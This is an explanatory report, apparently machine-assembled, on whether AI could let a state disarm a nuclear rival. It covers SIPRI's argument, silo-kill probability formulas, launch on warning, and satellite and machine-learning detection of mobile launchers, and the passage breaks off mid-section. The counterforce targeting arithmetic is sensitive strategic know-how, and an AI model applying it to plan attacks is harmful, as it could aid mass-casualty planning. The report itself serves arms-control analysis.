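# Whether AI could make a nuclear first strike pay by eliminating the adversary's retaliation

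## The argument, and how the threat of retaliation deters

A nuclear first strike is an attack with nuclear weapons on a state that has not yet used any. If the victim also has nuclear weapons, it can retaliate with whatever the attack fails to destroy. A state therefore deters nuclear attack by keeping forces that could survive one and then devastate the attacker, and by making sure its rivals know it.

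The nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel) all spend heavily to protect their forces from surprise attack. In the past decade, researchers have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could defeat those protections. Two branches of AI matter most to this question. Machine learning is software that picks up patterns from data, for instance to spot a missile truck in a satellite image. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a human operator, as when an uncrewed boat follows a submarine.

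The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, ran a two-year project on the subject and published its results in 2019 and 2020. The project produced the argument that AI would transform nuclear strategy if it let one state credibly threaten another's ability to retaliate, but that the technology was not ready to do that. Most of the later debate can be measured against this argument.

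### Why striking first is suicidal while retaliation is assured

A nuclear-armed state, A, is deciding whether to attack another, B. If B could not retaliate, A's leaders would weigh the attack much as strong states have always weighed attacks on weak ones. If B's forces would survive, A's leaders must weigh any gains against the loss of their own cities, possibly within the hour, and it is hard to name a gain worth that. So A holds back, however hostile it is. Strategists call B's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with devastating force a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, the situation is called mutual assured destruction.

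The attack that could change A's mind is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy or disable all of B's nuclear forces before B can use them. It is an extreme form of counterforce, which means aiming at an enemy's nuclear weapons and their support systems rather than its cities. The strike has to eliminate nearly all of B's forces, because even a small surviving force is enough to ruin the attacker. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that the one British submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads, each with a yield of around 100 kilotons, roughly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia has nearly twenty times as many usable warheads as Britain, yet a Russian strike that missed only that submarine would leave Britain able to hit about 40 Russian targets. A larger arsenal is even harder to reduce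 to so few warheads. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, and a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave nearly 90.

An attacker may also have to consider more than one country's arsenal. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their independent nuclear forces "can be coordinated" and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. A state that wanted to disarm one of them would have to seriously consider whether the other might retaliate.

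So far A has been choosing between attacking and staying at peace. In a crisis, A may instead be choosing between attacking and waiting to be attacked, and if its own forces are vulnerable, waiting can look worse. B can reason the same way about A, so the vulnerability of their weapons could push the two states towards war even if both would prefer peace. This is why *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the final report of the SIPRI project, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state has an incentive to launch a nuclear strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. Both parts of the definition depend on each side's confidence that its own retaliation would work, which requires weapons that are credible, effective and survivable.

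### How nuclear forces survive

Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a force remains usable after an attack. It comes from strength, movement, concealment or speed, and different weapons rely on different ones.

A silo is a hardened underground launch tube. It cannot move and satellites can see it, so the survival of the missile inside depends on the silo's strength, the number of silos, or launching before the attack arrives. Multiple-warhead missiles have weakened the first two protections. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can threaten missiles in up to ten silos. The third option, called launch on warning, means firing once sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead lands, so a false warning could start a war. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert to be able to do this, and they own nearly all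 of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads kept on high alert worldwide. China seems to be moving toward launch on warning too. The US Department of Defense assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

Bombers can take off on warning of an attack and, unlike missiles, can turn back, but they are easy to attack on the ground. Russia had around 67 long-range nuclear-capable bombers before 2025. That year Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several of them with drones, and Russia spread many of its bombers across additional airbases. Kristensen and Korda now count about 60.

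Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They have little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion and survive by moving and hiding. An attacker therefore needs to know where they are at the moment of the attack, which is much harder to learn than the fixed location of a silo.

Missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear ballistic missiles, are the best-hidden nuclear forces and so the most secure means of retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues describe them as the most survivable launch platform, because the oceans are immense and sensors work poorly under water. An attacker that cannot find the submarines cannot strike them first. They can also undermine stability, since a submarine close to an enemy's coast can deliver a very fast first strike.

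The United States and the Soviet Union each built land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, a combination that became known as the triad. They justified the expense by saying it would help their forces survive an attack. An attacker who learned to find submarines would still have to destroy the silos. Other states have made do with less, according to Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

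| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 for intercontinental missiles, in silos and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775, in silos and mobile, not all with a nuclear role | 6 | 20 bombers |
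| France | 290 | 280 | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | None | 4 | None |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 | 3 | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 | None | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 | None, though diesel-electric submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Number uncertain | None | None known |

The world has about 9,745 usable nuclear warheads. Of these, 4,012 are deployed, meaning they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in storage and need some preparation before use. Including retired warheads that await dismantling, the total is 12,187. These are estimates from public information, and they have become harder to make since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, ending its data exchanges.

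The table shows why the same technical advance would hurt some states badly and others hardly at all. A reliable way of finding submarines would put Britain's entire force at risk but would not affect Pakistan's. A reliable way of finding mobile launchers would threaten Russia's and China's forces but not Britain's or France's. The size of each arsenal also matters, and arsenals are changing. China has built some 320 silo launchers for one type of missile alone, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has today. Whether AI could make a first strike worthwhile may therefore depend on which state attacks and which is attacked.

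### What the SIPRI authors argued

In the concluding chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays by experts from Europe, Russia and the United States, Boulanin (2019) argued that AI would not fundamentally transform nuclear weapons and doctrines, at least not yet. He gave three reasons. Nuclear forces have used automation since the cold war, so newer AI extends an old practice. The people who run nuclear forces adopt technology slowly. Machine learning also raises testing problems that they would have to solve before trusting it.

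His third reason is the one relevant to a first strike. The "real gaming-changing [sic] scenario", Boulanin wrote, would be one in which AI lets a nuclear-armed state credibly threaten another's second-strike capability. He wrote that several projects aim at something like this, and gave the example of Sea Hunter, an American prototype of an uncrewed ship that could track submarines. He judged that such technologies were not yet mature enough to be a credible threat.

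Jean-Marc Rickli, who wrote an earlier chapter of Boulanin's volume, explains why that scenario would matter. Mutual assured destruction assumes that an attacker has no reason to strike when the defender can guarantee a response. An attack that destroyed a defender's whole nuclear arsenal was conceivable when it consisted of bombers and silos, but not once submarines carried nuclear missiles, because only a submarine's commander knew its location. Rickli feared that AI could reverse this by combining many sources of data to find and target launchers wherever they were. An attacker could then rule out retaliation, which would "invite a first strike".

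Put together, these passages support an argument in three steps:

1. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a state gains from striking first only if it escapes devastating retaliation.
2. AI that leaves the rival's retaliation intact does not provide that escape.
3. So AI gives a first-strike advantage only if it removes the retaliation.

Neither Boulanin nor Rickli states the argument in this form, and the "only if" is an inference. Boulanin names the development that would change the game, which implies that lesser ones would not, but he does not say that nothing else could. He was also asking about nuclear strategy as a whole, not just whether a first strike would benefit the attacker. His point makes the removal of retaliation necessary. Rickli comes close to making it sufficient as well, since he says that a first strike becomes tempting once retaliation is removed. A person could accept Boulanin's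 point and still doubt Rickli's, on the grounds that a government might not want to kill millions of people even if it could do so safely.

In another chapter of the volume, Michael Horowitz considers the defender and suggests that how a state uses autonomous systems may depend most on how vulnerable it thinks its second-strike capability is. This fits the argument's emphasis on retaliation, but it is a claim about how frightened states behave and doesn't give a necessary condition for an attacker to strike.

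The argument about retaliation concerns only whether a state can safely start a nuclear war. A state could still gain a good deal from AI in an ordinary war, even if its adversary could retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to the SIPRI volume's executive summary, AI is expected to bring major improvements in many areas of warfare, including the nuclear domain. Justin Bronk argues that pilotless combat aircraft could shift the balance in the air towards the attacker. Horowitz thinks the greatest nuclear danger may come from conventional forces that use AI to fight at machine speed, because a weaker nuclear power that fears losing quickly may adopt riskier launch policies.

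### How the view changed between 2018 and 2020

Boulanin (2018) gave the same three reasons in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, a few months before the volume appeared. He considered the idea that large numbers of uncrewed vehicles could make patrols by missile submarines obsolete, and concluded that, given the state of AI, sensors and power supplies, it was "bound to remain a very theoretical scenario for the foreseeable future". This is, if anything, more dismissive than the 2019 volume, where the word "yet" leaves slightly more room for the possibility.

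The final report of 2020 complicates the argument as well as the forecast. Boulanin and colleagues still thought missile submarines were unlikely to become easy targets, and they expected the latest advances to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. But they added that uncrewed vessels could give their owner a significant military advantage without making submarines obsolete, for example by watching the narrow waters that submarines must cross to reach their patrol areas. That would be a much bigger problem for a state with few submarines than for one with many.

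They also concluded that AI's effect would depend on the balance between the two states. Where AI widens an existing gap between a strong and a weak nuclear power, it could be destabilising. Where the two are roughly matched, it might even be stabilising, by giving each more confidence in its warning systems and its own forces. On this view, AI could reduce retaliation without eliminating it, and the reduction could still benefit the attacker.

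### Two claims to test

The SIPRI argument contains a conditional and a forecast, and evidence against one need not touch the other.

The conditional is that AI yields a first-strike advantage only if it removes retaliation. If this is right, it was right in 1960 for any technology and will be right for AI systems nobody has built. Its second step is hard to dispute because it is close to true by definition. The first step is easier to dispute, particularly the word "devastating". Forty warheads on forty cities is devastating by anyone's standard. Whether two warheads are, or one, or a 5 per cent chance of one, depends on the attacker's leaders and on what they think will happen if they wait. A state might also settle for damage limitation, which means attacking or intercepting enemy nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do, without expecting to stop all of it. If leaders would accept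 some retaliation to avoid much more, AI could make a first strike attractive well before it made one safe. The conditional would then hold only in a weaker form, that AI has to push retaliation below the level the attacker is prepared to suffer, and the higher that level is, the weaker the claim becomes.

An attacker also has to know in advance that the strike will work, and nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent. A cautious government might therefore not be tempted even by a capability that would succeed. Rickli and Boulanin both stressed that a defender may take alarm at a capability that does not exist.

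The forecast that AI will not soon provide this capability was made between 2018 and 2020, and it can go out of date. It rested partly on the weaknesses of the AI of the time, which Boulanin's volume described as brittle: it did well on the task it had trained for but could fail badly when conditions changed slightly. It also rested on obstacles that have little to do with software, such as the way seawater muffles and distorts sound. Better AI directly reduces the weaknesses in AI itself, but it may or may not help with the other obstacles.

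The volume also set aside superintelligent AI, which its executive summary said policymakers should not be worrying about. Horowitz confined his chapter to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for one task, because advances there were more certain and easier to analyse. Those choices were reasonable for 2019, but they mean that the forecast does not cover a state whose AI could do the work of large numbers of scientists and engineers. Someone who thinks such AI is likely can therefore accept every technical assessment in the volume without being reassured.

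In more recent evidence from SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it mainly does supporting jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. This is weak evidence about how well AI could find another state's nuclear forces, because it describes how states use AI in their own, under heavy secrecy.

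### The routes to removing retaliation

For retaliation to happen, weapons have to survive the attack, someone has to order their use and get the order through, and enough warheads have to reach their targets. An attacker can try to prevent each of these.

The most direct way to prevent retaliation is to destroy the adversary's nuclear weapons. For silos, this depends mostly on accuracy, numbers and timing. For mobile launchers and submarines, the attacker must also find them and track them until the strike arrives, and machine learning and uncrewed vehicles have attracted most attention for this task. The attacker could also use non-nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point to better-guided conventional missiles and stealthy pilotless aircraft as possible threats to nuclear weapons.

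The attacker can also try to stop the order to fire. A state detects an attack and orders nuclear use through its nuclear command and control, which consists of sensors, command posts, communications and procedures. Bombs, jamming or a cyberattack could in principle disable this system, so that nobody could launch the missiles that were still intact.

Last, the attacker can intercept the weapons the victim fires back. AI could help missile defences detect and track incoming warheads, and defences that could not stop a full retaliatory attack might cope with one weakened by the first strike.

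Boulanin and colleagues also list autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons as a use of AI that could upset deterrence, but these mostly help the defender. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, is a way to get a warhead to its target when other delivery systems may have failed.

The routes can reinforce one another. If a strike destroys 90 per cent of a force and missile defences stop half of the remaining missiles, only 5 per cent of the original force gets through, though neither the strike nor the defences are perfect. But the routes can also interfere with one another, because the defender can react to one before the others take effect. Sinking submarines one by one over several days would alert the crews in the missile silos, and a cyberattack on the command network might lead a nervous government to fire while it still could. To disarm a rival that has several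 kinds of weapon, the attacker therefore has to disable all of them at nearly the same moment.

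## Destroying missile silos, and the arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker already knows where an adversary's silos are and, in peacetime, where to find its submarines in port, bombers at their bases and mobile launchers in their garages. The difficulty is destroying every one before the weapons can leave. For silos, analysts have used the same basic formula for decades to calculate the odds of destroying them.

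### The odds against one silo

A silo's strength is usually given as the overpressure (air pressure above normal) that it can withstand, in pounds per square inch, or psi. For a particular warhead and silo, the lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The warhead's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), which is the median miss distance: half of all warheads land closer to the target than this and half land further away. If the misses scatter randomly around the target, a warhead that works properly destroys the silo with probability

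P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the median miss distance (CEP), P is 50 per cent. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) write that a Soviet half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of a 2,000 psi American silo to destroy it, and that the best Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 250 metres. The ratio of lethal radius to CEP, squared, is 1.44, so P is 63 per cent.

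Missiles also break down. If R is the share that work and the attacker sends n warheads from different missiles, the silo survives only if all n fail to destroy it, so the chance of destroying it is 1 − (1 − R × P)^n. With 75 per cent reliability, one Soviet warhead had a 47 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two had a 72 per cent chance.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power in this formula. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP raises P by the same amount. If the Soviet missiles had been accurate to 125 metres, P would have been 98 per cent.

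### What better accuracy has done

Missiles have improved by about that much. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) calculates the chance that old and new US weapons would destroy a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. In 1985 a warhead on a Minuteman III, the main US land-based missile, had a CEP of 183 metres and a 54 per cent chance of success. Better guidance cut the CEP to 120 metres and raised the chance to 74 per cent. For submarine missiles the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent, which turned them from weapons for destroying cities into weapons that could destroy silos.

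Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, puts the chance that two Minuteman warheads would destroy one silo at roughly 79 per cent in 1985 and 96 per cent now. The 1985 figure follows from the 54 per cent for a single warhead given above. The current figure seems slightly high, since two independent shots at 74 per cent each give 93 per cent. Reaching 96 per cent requires 80 per cent per shot, which is the submarine missile's figure. Out of a hundred silos, about seven would survive at 93 per cent and four at 96 per cent.

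Fratricide, in which a nuclear explosion can destroy or deflect other warheads arriving nearby, limits the benefit of sending more warheads at each silo. Planners have to space two warheads at least three to five seconds apart to protect the second from the first one's blast and radiation. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, debris forms a dust cloud that can wreck a warhead flying into it, and the particles take about 20 minutes to settle. In practice, these effects limited attackers to two warheads per silo.

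Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely solved this problem. A warhead that hits destroys the silo, and a missile that malfunctions usually doesn't cause an explosion near it. Only a warhead that reaches the target area and misses leaves the silo intact under a cloud that protects it from later warheads. Misses are now rare enough to make a third warhead worth sending. The attacker could also replace missiles that fail during launch, because the United States has been able to retarget its land-based missiles within minutes since the 1990s and its submarine missiles since the early 2000s. In their model, a two-warhead attack with 1985 missiles leaves 42 of 200 silos intact. With the best submarine missile, 90 per cent reliability and either a third warhead or rapid replacement, the expected number of survivors falls to zero.

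A replacement warhead that arrived several minutes late would be vulnerable because it would have to fly through dust from explosions at neighbouring silos, even if every warhead aimed at those silos had hit. Bunn and Tsipis put the spacing in an American missile field at roughly eight kilometres, and calculated that the clouds from half-megaton explosions would merge and cover the whole field within ten minutes. Smaller warheads would raise less dust, but nobody has tested fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another warhead, so nobody knows how much the dust would matter.

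### Smaller weapons and fewer deaths

A disarming strike has usually implied millions of civilian deaths, mostly from fallout. To destroy a silo, a powerful warhead has to explode so low that its fireball sucks up debris, which then falls as radioactive dust. A weak enough weapon can destroy a silo from higher up, in an airburst that produces little fallout, but only if it is extremely accurate.

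Lieber and Press used US Defense Department software to compare the two methods against five hardened sites at made-up locations around the edge of North Korea. In the first simulated attack, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploded at ground level and killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploded in the air. Each site still had more than a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and deaths were comparable to those from conventional operations, provided the sites were outside cities.

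This result is striking for a small arsenal but hard to extend to a large field of silos. The model used four bombs per site, so China's 320 new silos would take 1,280 bombs, all delivered by aircraft that would need to arrive without alerting anyone. The bombs would also have to be accurate to 10 to 15 metres. According to the 2017 article, the new B61-12 bomb could probably achieve this, but Press later put its accuracy at perhaps 30 metres. Missiles are faster, and a 5-kiloton missile warhead with a CEP of about 50 metres could destroy a hard target. But a low-fallout attack on a 3,000 psi silo is limited to 0.35 kilotons, so that warhead would still produce some fallout.

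Conventional weapons would avoid fallout. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear weapons in past crises strongly preferred conventional means. But conventional weapons leave less room for error. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, note that the most powerful conventional bombs have the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, against about 300 tons for the smallest US nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon has to hit a silo directly, and jamming or bad weather could make it miss.

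### Why 96 per cent is not enough

Even with a 96 per cent chance of destroying each silo, an attacker who needs to destroy 100 should expect four to survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.96^100, or 1.7 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo.

| Chance of success per warhead | Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
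|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2 | 79% | 21 | Practically zero |
| 80% | 2 | 96% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 2 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 90% | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last two rows assume that a single submarine-launched warhead has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, a figure from *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press. On paper, then, existing missiles can achieve the required odds if the attacker can send three warheads at every silo. Against China's 320 silos, that would take 960 warheads, more than half of all deployed US warheads, and give a 73 per cent chance of destroying every silo. Unless the attacker knew which silos were empty, it would have to hit those too.

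Other models are much less favourable to the attacker. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes calculations of a Russian strike on the American silos, assuming that no Russian missile malfunctioned and no fratricide occurred. Between about 102 and 205 US missiles survived, depending on the size of the attack. Lieber and Press modelled a different attacker and different weapons, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the outcome depends on the model's inputs.

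### When failures are not independent

The table assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, which would let an attacker using thousands of warheads predict the overall result quite precisely. But real warheads share designs, software, maps and weather, so many can fail for the same reason. If the attacker has mapped one silo 20 metres too far south, it has probably misplaced the neighbouring silos as well. Bunn and Tsipis list other shared errors, including mistakes in the model of the earth's gravity along the flight path and unexpected winds over the missile field. With an error like this, all the warheads in a 2,000-warhead attack may succeed or fail together, so their number would not make the result more predictable.

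If there is a 5 per cent chance that some hidden flaw would ruin most of the attack, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95 per cent, however many warheads the attacker adds. Sending three missiles of the same design protects against a bad component in one but not against a design fault in all three.

Shared failures can also improve the odds of a perfect strike. If 100 silos would either all be destroyed or all survive, a 96 per cent chance of destroying each one would also be a 96 per cent chance of destroying them all, compared with 1.7 per cent if the outcomes were independent. But in the other 4 per cent of cases the attacker would face 100 surviving missiles instead of a handful. A government would have to be very sure of its estimate before accepting that risk.

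Such confidence would be hard to justify. When Bunn and Tsipis wrote, the United States typically gave a new missile 25 to 30 test flights, then five to ten a year. Thirty flights without a failure would be decent evidence that a missile works at least 90 per cent of the time, but they would not rule out a fault that appears only on the wartime route or only when crews launch hundreds of missiles together. No country had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even the owners could only estimate how strong their silos were.

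These uncertainties add up. American officials at the time feared a window of vulnerability, when the Soviet Union's ability to disarm the United States would exceed the American ability to respond. Starting from the 72 per cent above, Bunn and Tsipis found that a CEP 10 per cent worse than expected would cut the share of silos destroyed to 66 per cent. If reliability, yield, silo strength and fratricide also turned out badly, the share would fall to 45 per cent. Modern accuracy has made some of these uncertainties less important. The same 10 per cent error would lower the chance that two of today's Minuteman warheads destroy a silo only from 93 to about 91 per cent. But better accuracy doesn't prevent a shared malfunction, and even a two-point drop is too much for an attacker who needs to destroy every silo.

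### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, applied this kind of arithmetic to a whole arsenal. They modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, with 2,890 nuclear weapons used against 799 targets. They concluded that the United States could conceivably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces, an ability they called nuclear primacy.

The conclusion drew much criticism. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about the article, James Wirtz argued that the model's assumptions had determined its result. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile launchers in garrison. It also assumed that the United States could prepare its entire force without Russia noticing, and that Russia could not fire before the first warheads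 landed. Wirtz thought American officials would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to act on such assumptions. An earlier estimate for a larger attack was 25 to 54 million people killed or injured, and he expected Russian casualties near the low end of that range.

He also argued that any surprise attack is hard to time. The target's forces are exposed when relations are calm, but nobody has a reason to strike then. A crisis might give somebody a reason, but by that point the target has probably sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the field.

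Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, raised the same objection in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). He also disputed some of the article's facts, including its claim that Russian mobile launchers rarely patrolled. He replied that there was little evidence either way and that assuming none were out was a stretch. In the comments below his post, Lieber and Press agreed that a surprise attack out of nowhere was implausible and that Russia could make its forces safer in a crisis. They had chosen Russia because it was the hardest case, and they thought the United States was building these capabilities with China in mind.

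So the model is best read as showing that Russia's peacetime forces had become vulnerable if everything went right for the attacker. Even the original article said that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. The United States also no longer deploys enough warheads to repeat the attack modelled in 2006. It would first have to bring more than a thousand others out of storage, and Russia might well notice.

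### Launching before the warheads land

All of these calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. If the victim launches on warning, the attacker destroys empty silos. Launch on warning is probably the biggest obstacle to disarming a state with silos, and Lieber and Press acknowledge that their 2017 model leaves it out.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. By the US estimate given earlier, a Chinese command centre would have an alert about five minutes after launch, which leaves about 25 minutes to respond. In the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale (2026) estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. If so, they could launch in time, with at most about 10 minutes to spare.

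Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast would change this. Pimpale estimates that they could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, less time than the leaders need. Submarines can also fire from unexpected directions that the victim's radars may not cover.

The attacker would have difficulty getting enough warheads close enough. The United States has about 1,000 warheads on its submarine missiles. Aiming three at each of China's 320 silos would use nearly all of them, and states normally keep only some of their submarines at sea. Sending out the rest would visibly signal preparation. The attacker could use land-based missiles for the remaining targets, but for all the warheads to land together, it would have to launch those missiles about 20 minutes before the submarines fired, and the victim's satellites would detect them. If the submarines fired first, the victim would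 have those 20 minutes to respond from the silos they had not hit.

Geography also makes a disarming strike on Russia harder. Podvig argued that missiles fired from the Pacific, where Russia's radar coverage had a gap, could not reach all the targets in a first strike. Lieber and Press answered that stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles could attack western Russia. But bombers and cruise missiles are much slower than ballistic missiles and would have to stay undetected for hours.

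An attacker has one other way to keep missiles in their silos: pindown, which means exploding warheads above the missile field at regular intervals to destroy any missile that takes off. This uses more warheads, and it can start only once the first warheads have arrived.

In 2006, Lieber and Press thought Russia's leaders would not launch on a warning that might be false, and cited Podvig's own view that those leaders distrusted their warning system. Russia was already upgrading the system by then. In any case, the attacker has to be confident that the victim will hesitate, so the victim only has to leave some doubt that it will.

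### What AI would add

AI helps less against silos than against forces that hide. Press believes the computer revolution has made nuclear forces much more vulnerable, and he sees a role for AI in searching for mobile launchers and sorting intelligence. But he attributes the gains in weapon accuracy mainly to better gyroscopes, accelerometers and similar instruments. Designers also avoid guiding nuclear weapons with outside signals, which an enemy could jam or corrupt.

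An AI system would also have little opportunity to steer a ballistic missile. The engines and final adjustments take up only the first several minutes of flight, and the warhead then falls freely to its target. AI could improve the models of gravity and weather used to set the warhead's course, and might use test data to find faults that engineers had missed. But most modern warheads that work already land close enough to destroy a silo, so the remaining failures are largely mechanical.

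AI could still speed up the design of better weapons. Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could produce guidance precise enough for very small warheads, cutting civilian deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands. He thinks this would make a strike easier for leaders to contemplate but would not affect its technical feasibility. Better guidance could matter more for conventional weapons, which have to hit the silo itself and can steer until the last moment. A missile that recognised its target by sight would be harder to jam than one that relied on satellite navigation.

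Pimpale also accepts that even a very capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments. For a disarming strike, these experiments include full flight tests, which rivals watch closely, and a test of a nuclear weapon against a real silo, which would be hard to keep secret. AI could give a government much better simulations, but leaders would still have to trust them without a realistic test.

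Silos were therefore vulnerable before modern AI, and more AI would improve the odds of hitting them only slightly. The missiles inside are protected by the chance that the victim will launch them before the attacking warheads arrive. If AI makes a large difference to this part of a disarming strike, it will more likely do so by delaying or corrupting the victim's warning than by making warheads more accurate.

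## Finding mobile missile launchers

A 100-kiloton warhead can destroy a mobile launcher from nearly three kilometres away, so accuracy matters much less than it does against a silo. The difficulty is knowing where the launcher will be when the warhead arrives.

To find and strike mobile launchers, an attacker has to collect radar, optical and signals data over a wide area, detect vehicles that might be launchers, identify the real ones, keep track of them between sightings, and get their locations to a weapon that can arrive in time. If any step fails, the launcher may survive. Machine learning helps most with detecting and identifying vehicles, and somewhat with tracking them. Satellite coverage, weather, terrain and the flight time of weapons limit the other steps.

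Lieber and Press write in a Belfer Center brief that the United States and its allies had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that the United States would do better today because its radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved and it can process and send data much faster.

### Collecting the data

Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that, on average, places on land have both about 30 per cent of the time. They also checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Better software can't find a launcher in an optical image if thick cloud hides it.

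Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received at many points along a satellite's path to produce a sharp picture of stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects the small change in the frequency of an echo from something moving towards or away from the satellite. An attacker needs both, since moving-target radar can't detect a launcher that has parked.

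Continuous radar coverage used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran cite a cost of $66–95 billion to build the system and run it for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, it would have observed fairly fast vehicles in a given area only 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

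Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that cost $5–10 million each and can show details as small as 25 centimetres, and at least four other companies plan similar fleets. Each small satellite covers about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one in the 2007 study, so matching the area covered by the study's 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion to build. This estimate is low, because detecting slow vehicles takes larger antennas or even more satellites, but cost is still a weaker obstacle than it was.

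Satellites can also pick up radio signals and locate their source. Launcher crews can respond by using landlines or very short transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran say the crews could also cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

AI is increasingly used to combine all this data. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes radar satellites, optical satellites, AI and automated targeting merging into one system that can watch the world almost continuously and in nearly real time. Such a system would be very useful in a conventional war, but a disarming strike is more demanding, because losing track of a few launchers for 20 minutes could ruin it.

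### Telling launchers from other trucks

A wide radar scan may show only that a truck-sized object is moving. The attacker then has to examine it with a sharper sensor, and no team of analysts could check the images of every truck in a large country. Machine learning can sort through them much faster. Press expects hiding to become steadily harder as algorithms train on more data about what launchers look like and how they behave.

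Ordinary trucks vastly outnumber launchers, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If software examined 300,000 trucks and wrongly flagged one in a thousand as launchers, the attacker would have 300 false targets and would need to check each with another sensor or use warheads on it.

The defender can also make launchers look like ordinary trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. AI can't find a difference that the image doesn't contain, but it might use other clues, such as a truck having come out of a missile base or travelling with an escort. The defender would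 therefore have to disguise the unit's behaviour as well as the vehicle.

Camouflage netting can hide a parked launcher or distort its heat signature, and jammers and radar-absorbing materials can interfere with radar. A defender may also save some of these measures for wartime, so that software trained on launchers in peacetime would face unfamiliar netting, jamming and decoys. In a long conventional war, engineers could collect new examples and retrain the software. Fetter and Sankaran think there would probably be no time for that in the run-up to a nuclear war.

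### Keeping track of a launcher

After identifying a launcher, the attacker has to keep track of it among other vehicles. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examines how Chinese launchers could escape 21 radar satellites that the United States was then planning. Li's example was the DF-31, an intercontinental missile whose 18-metre launcher can use ordinary roads.

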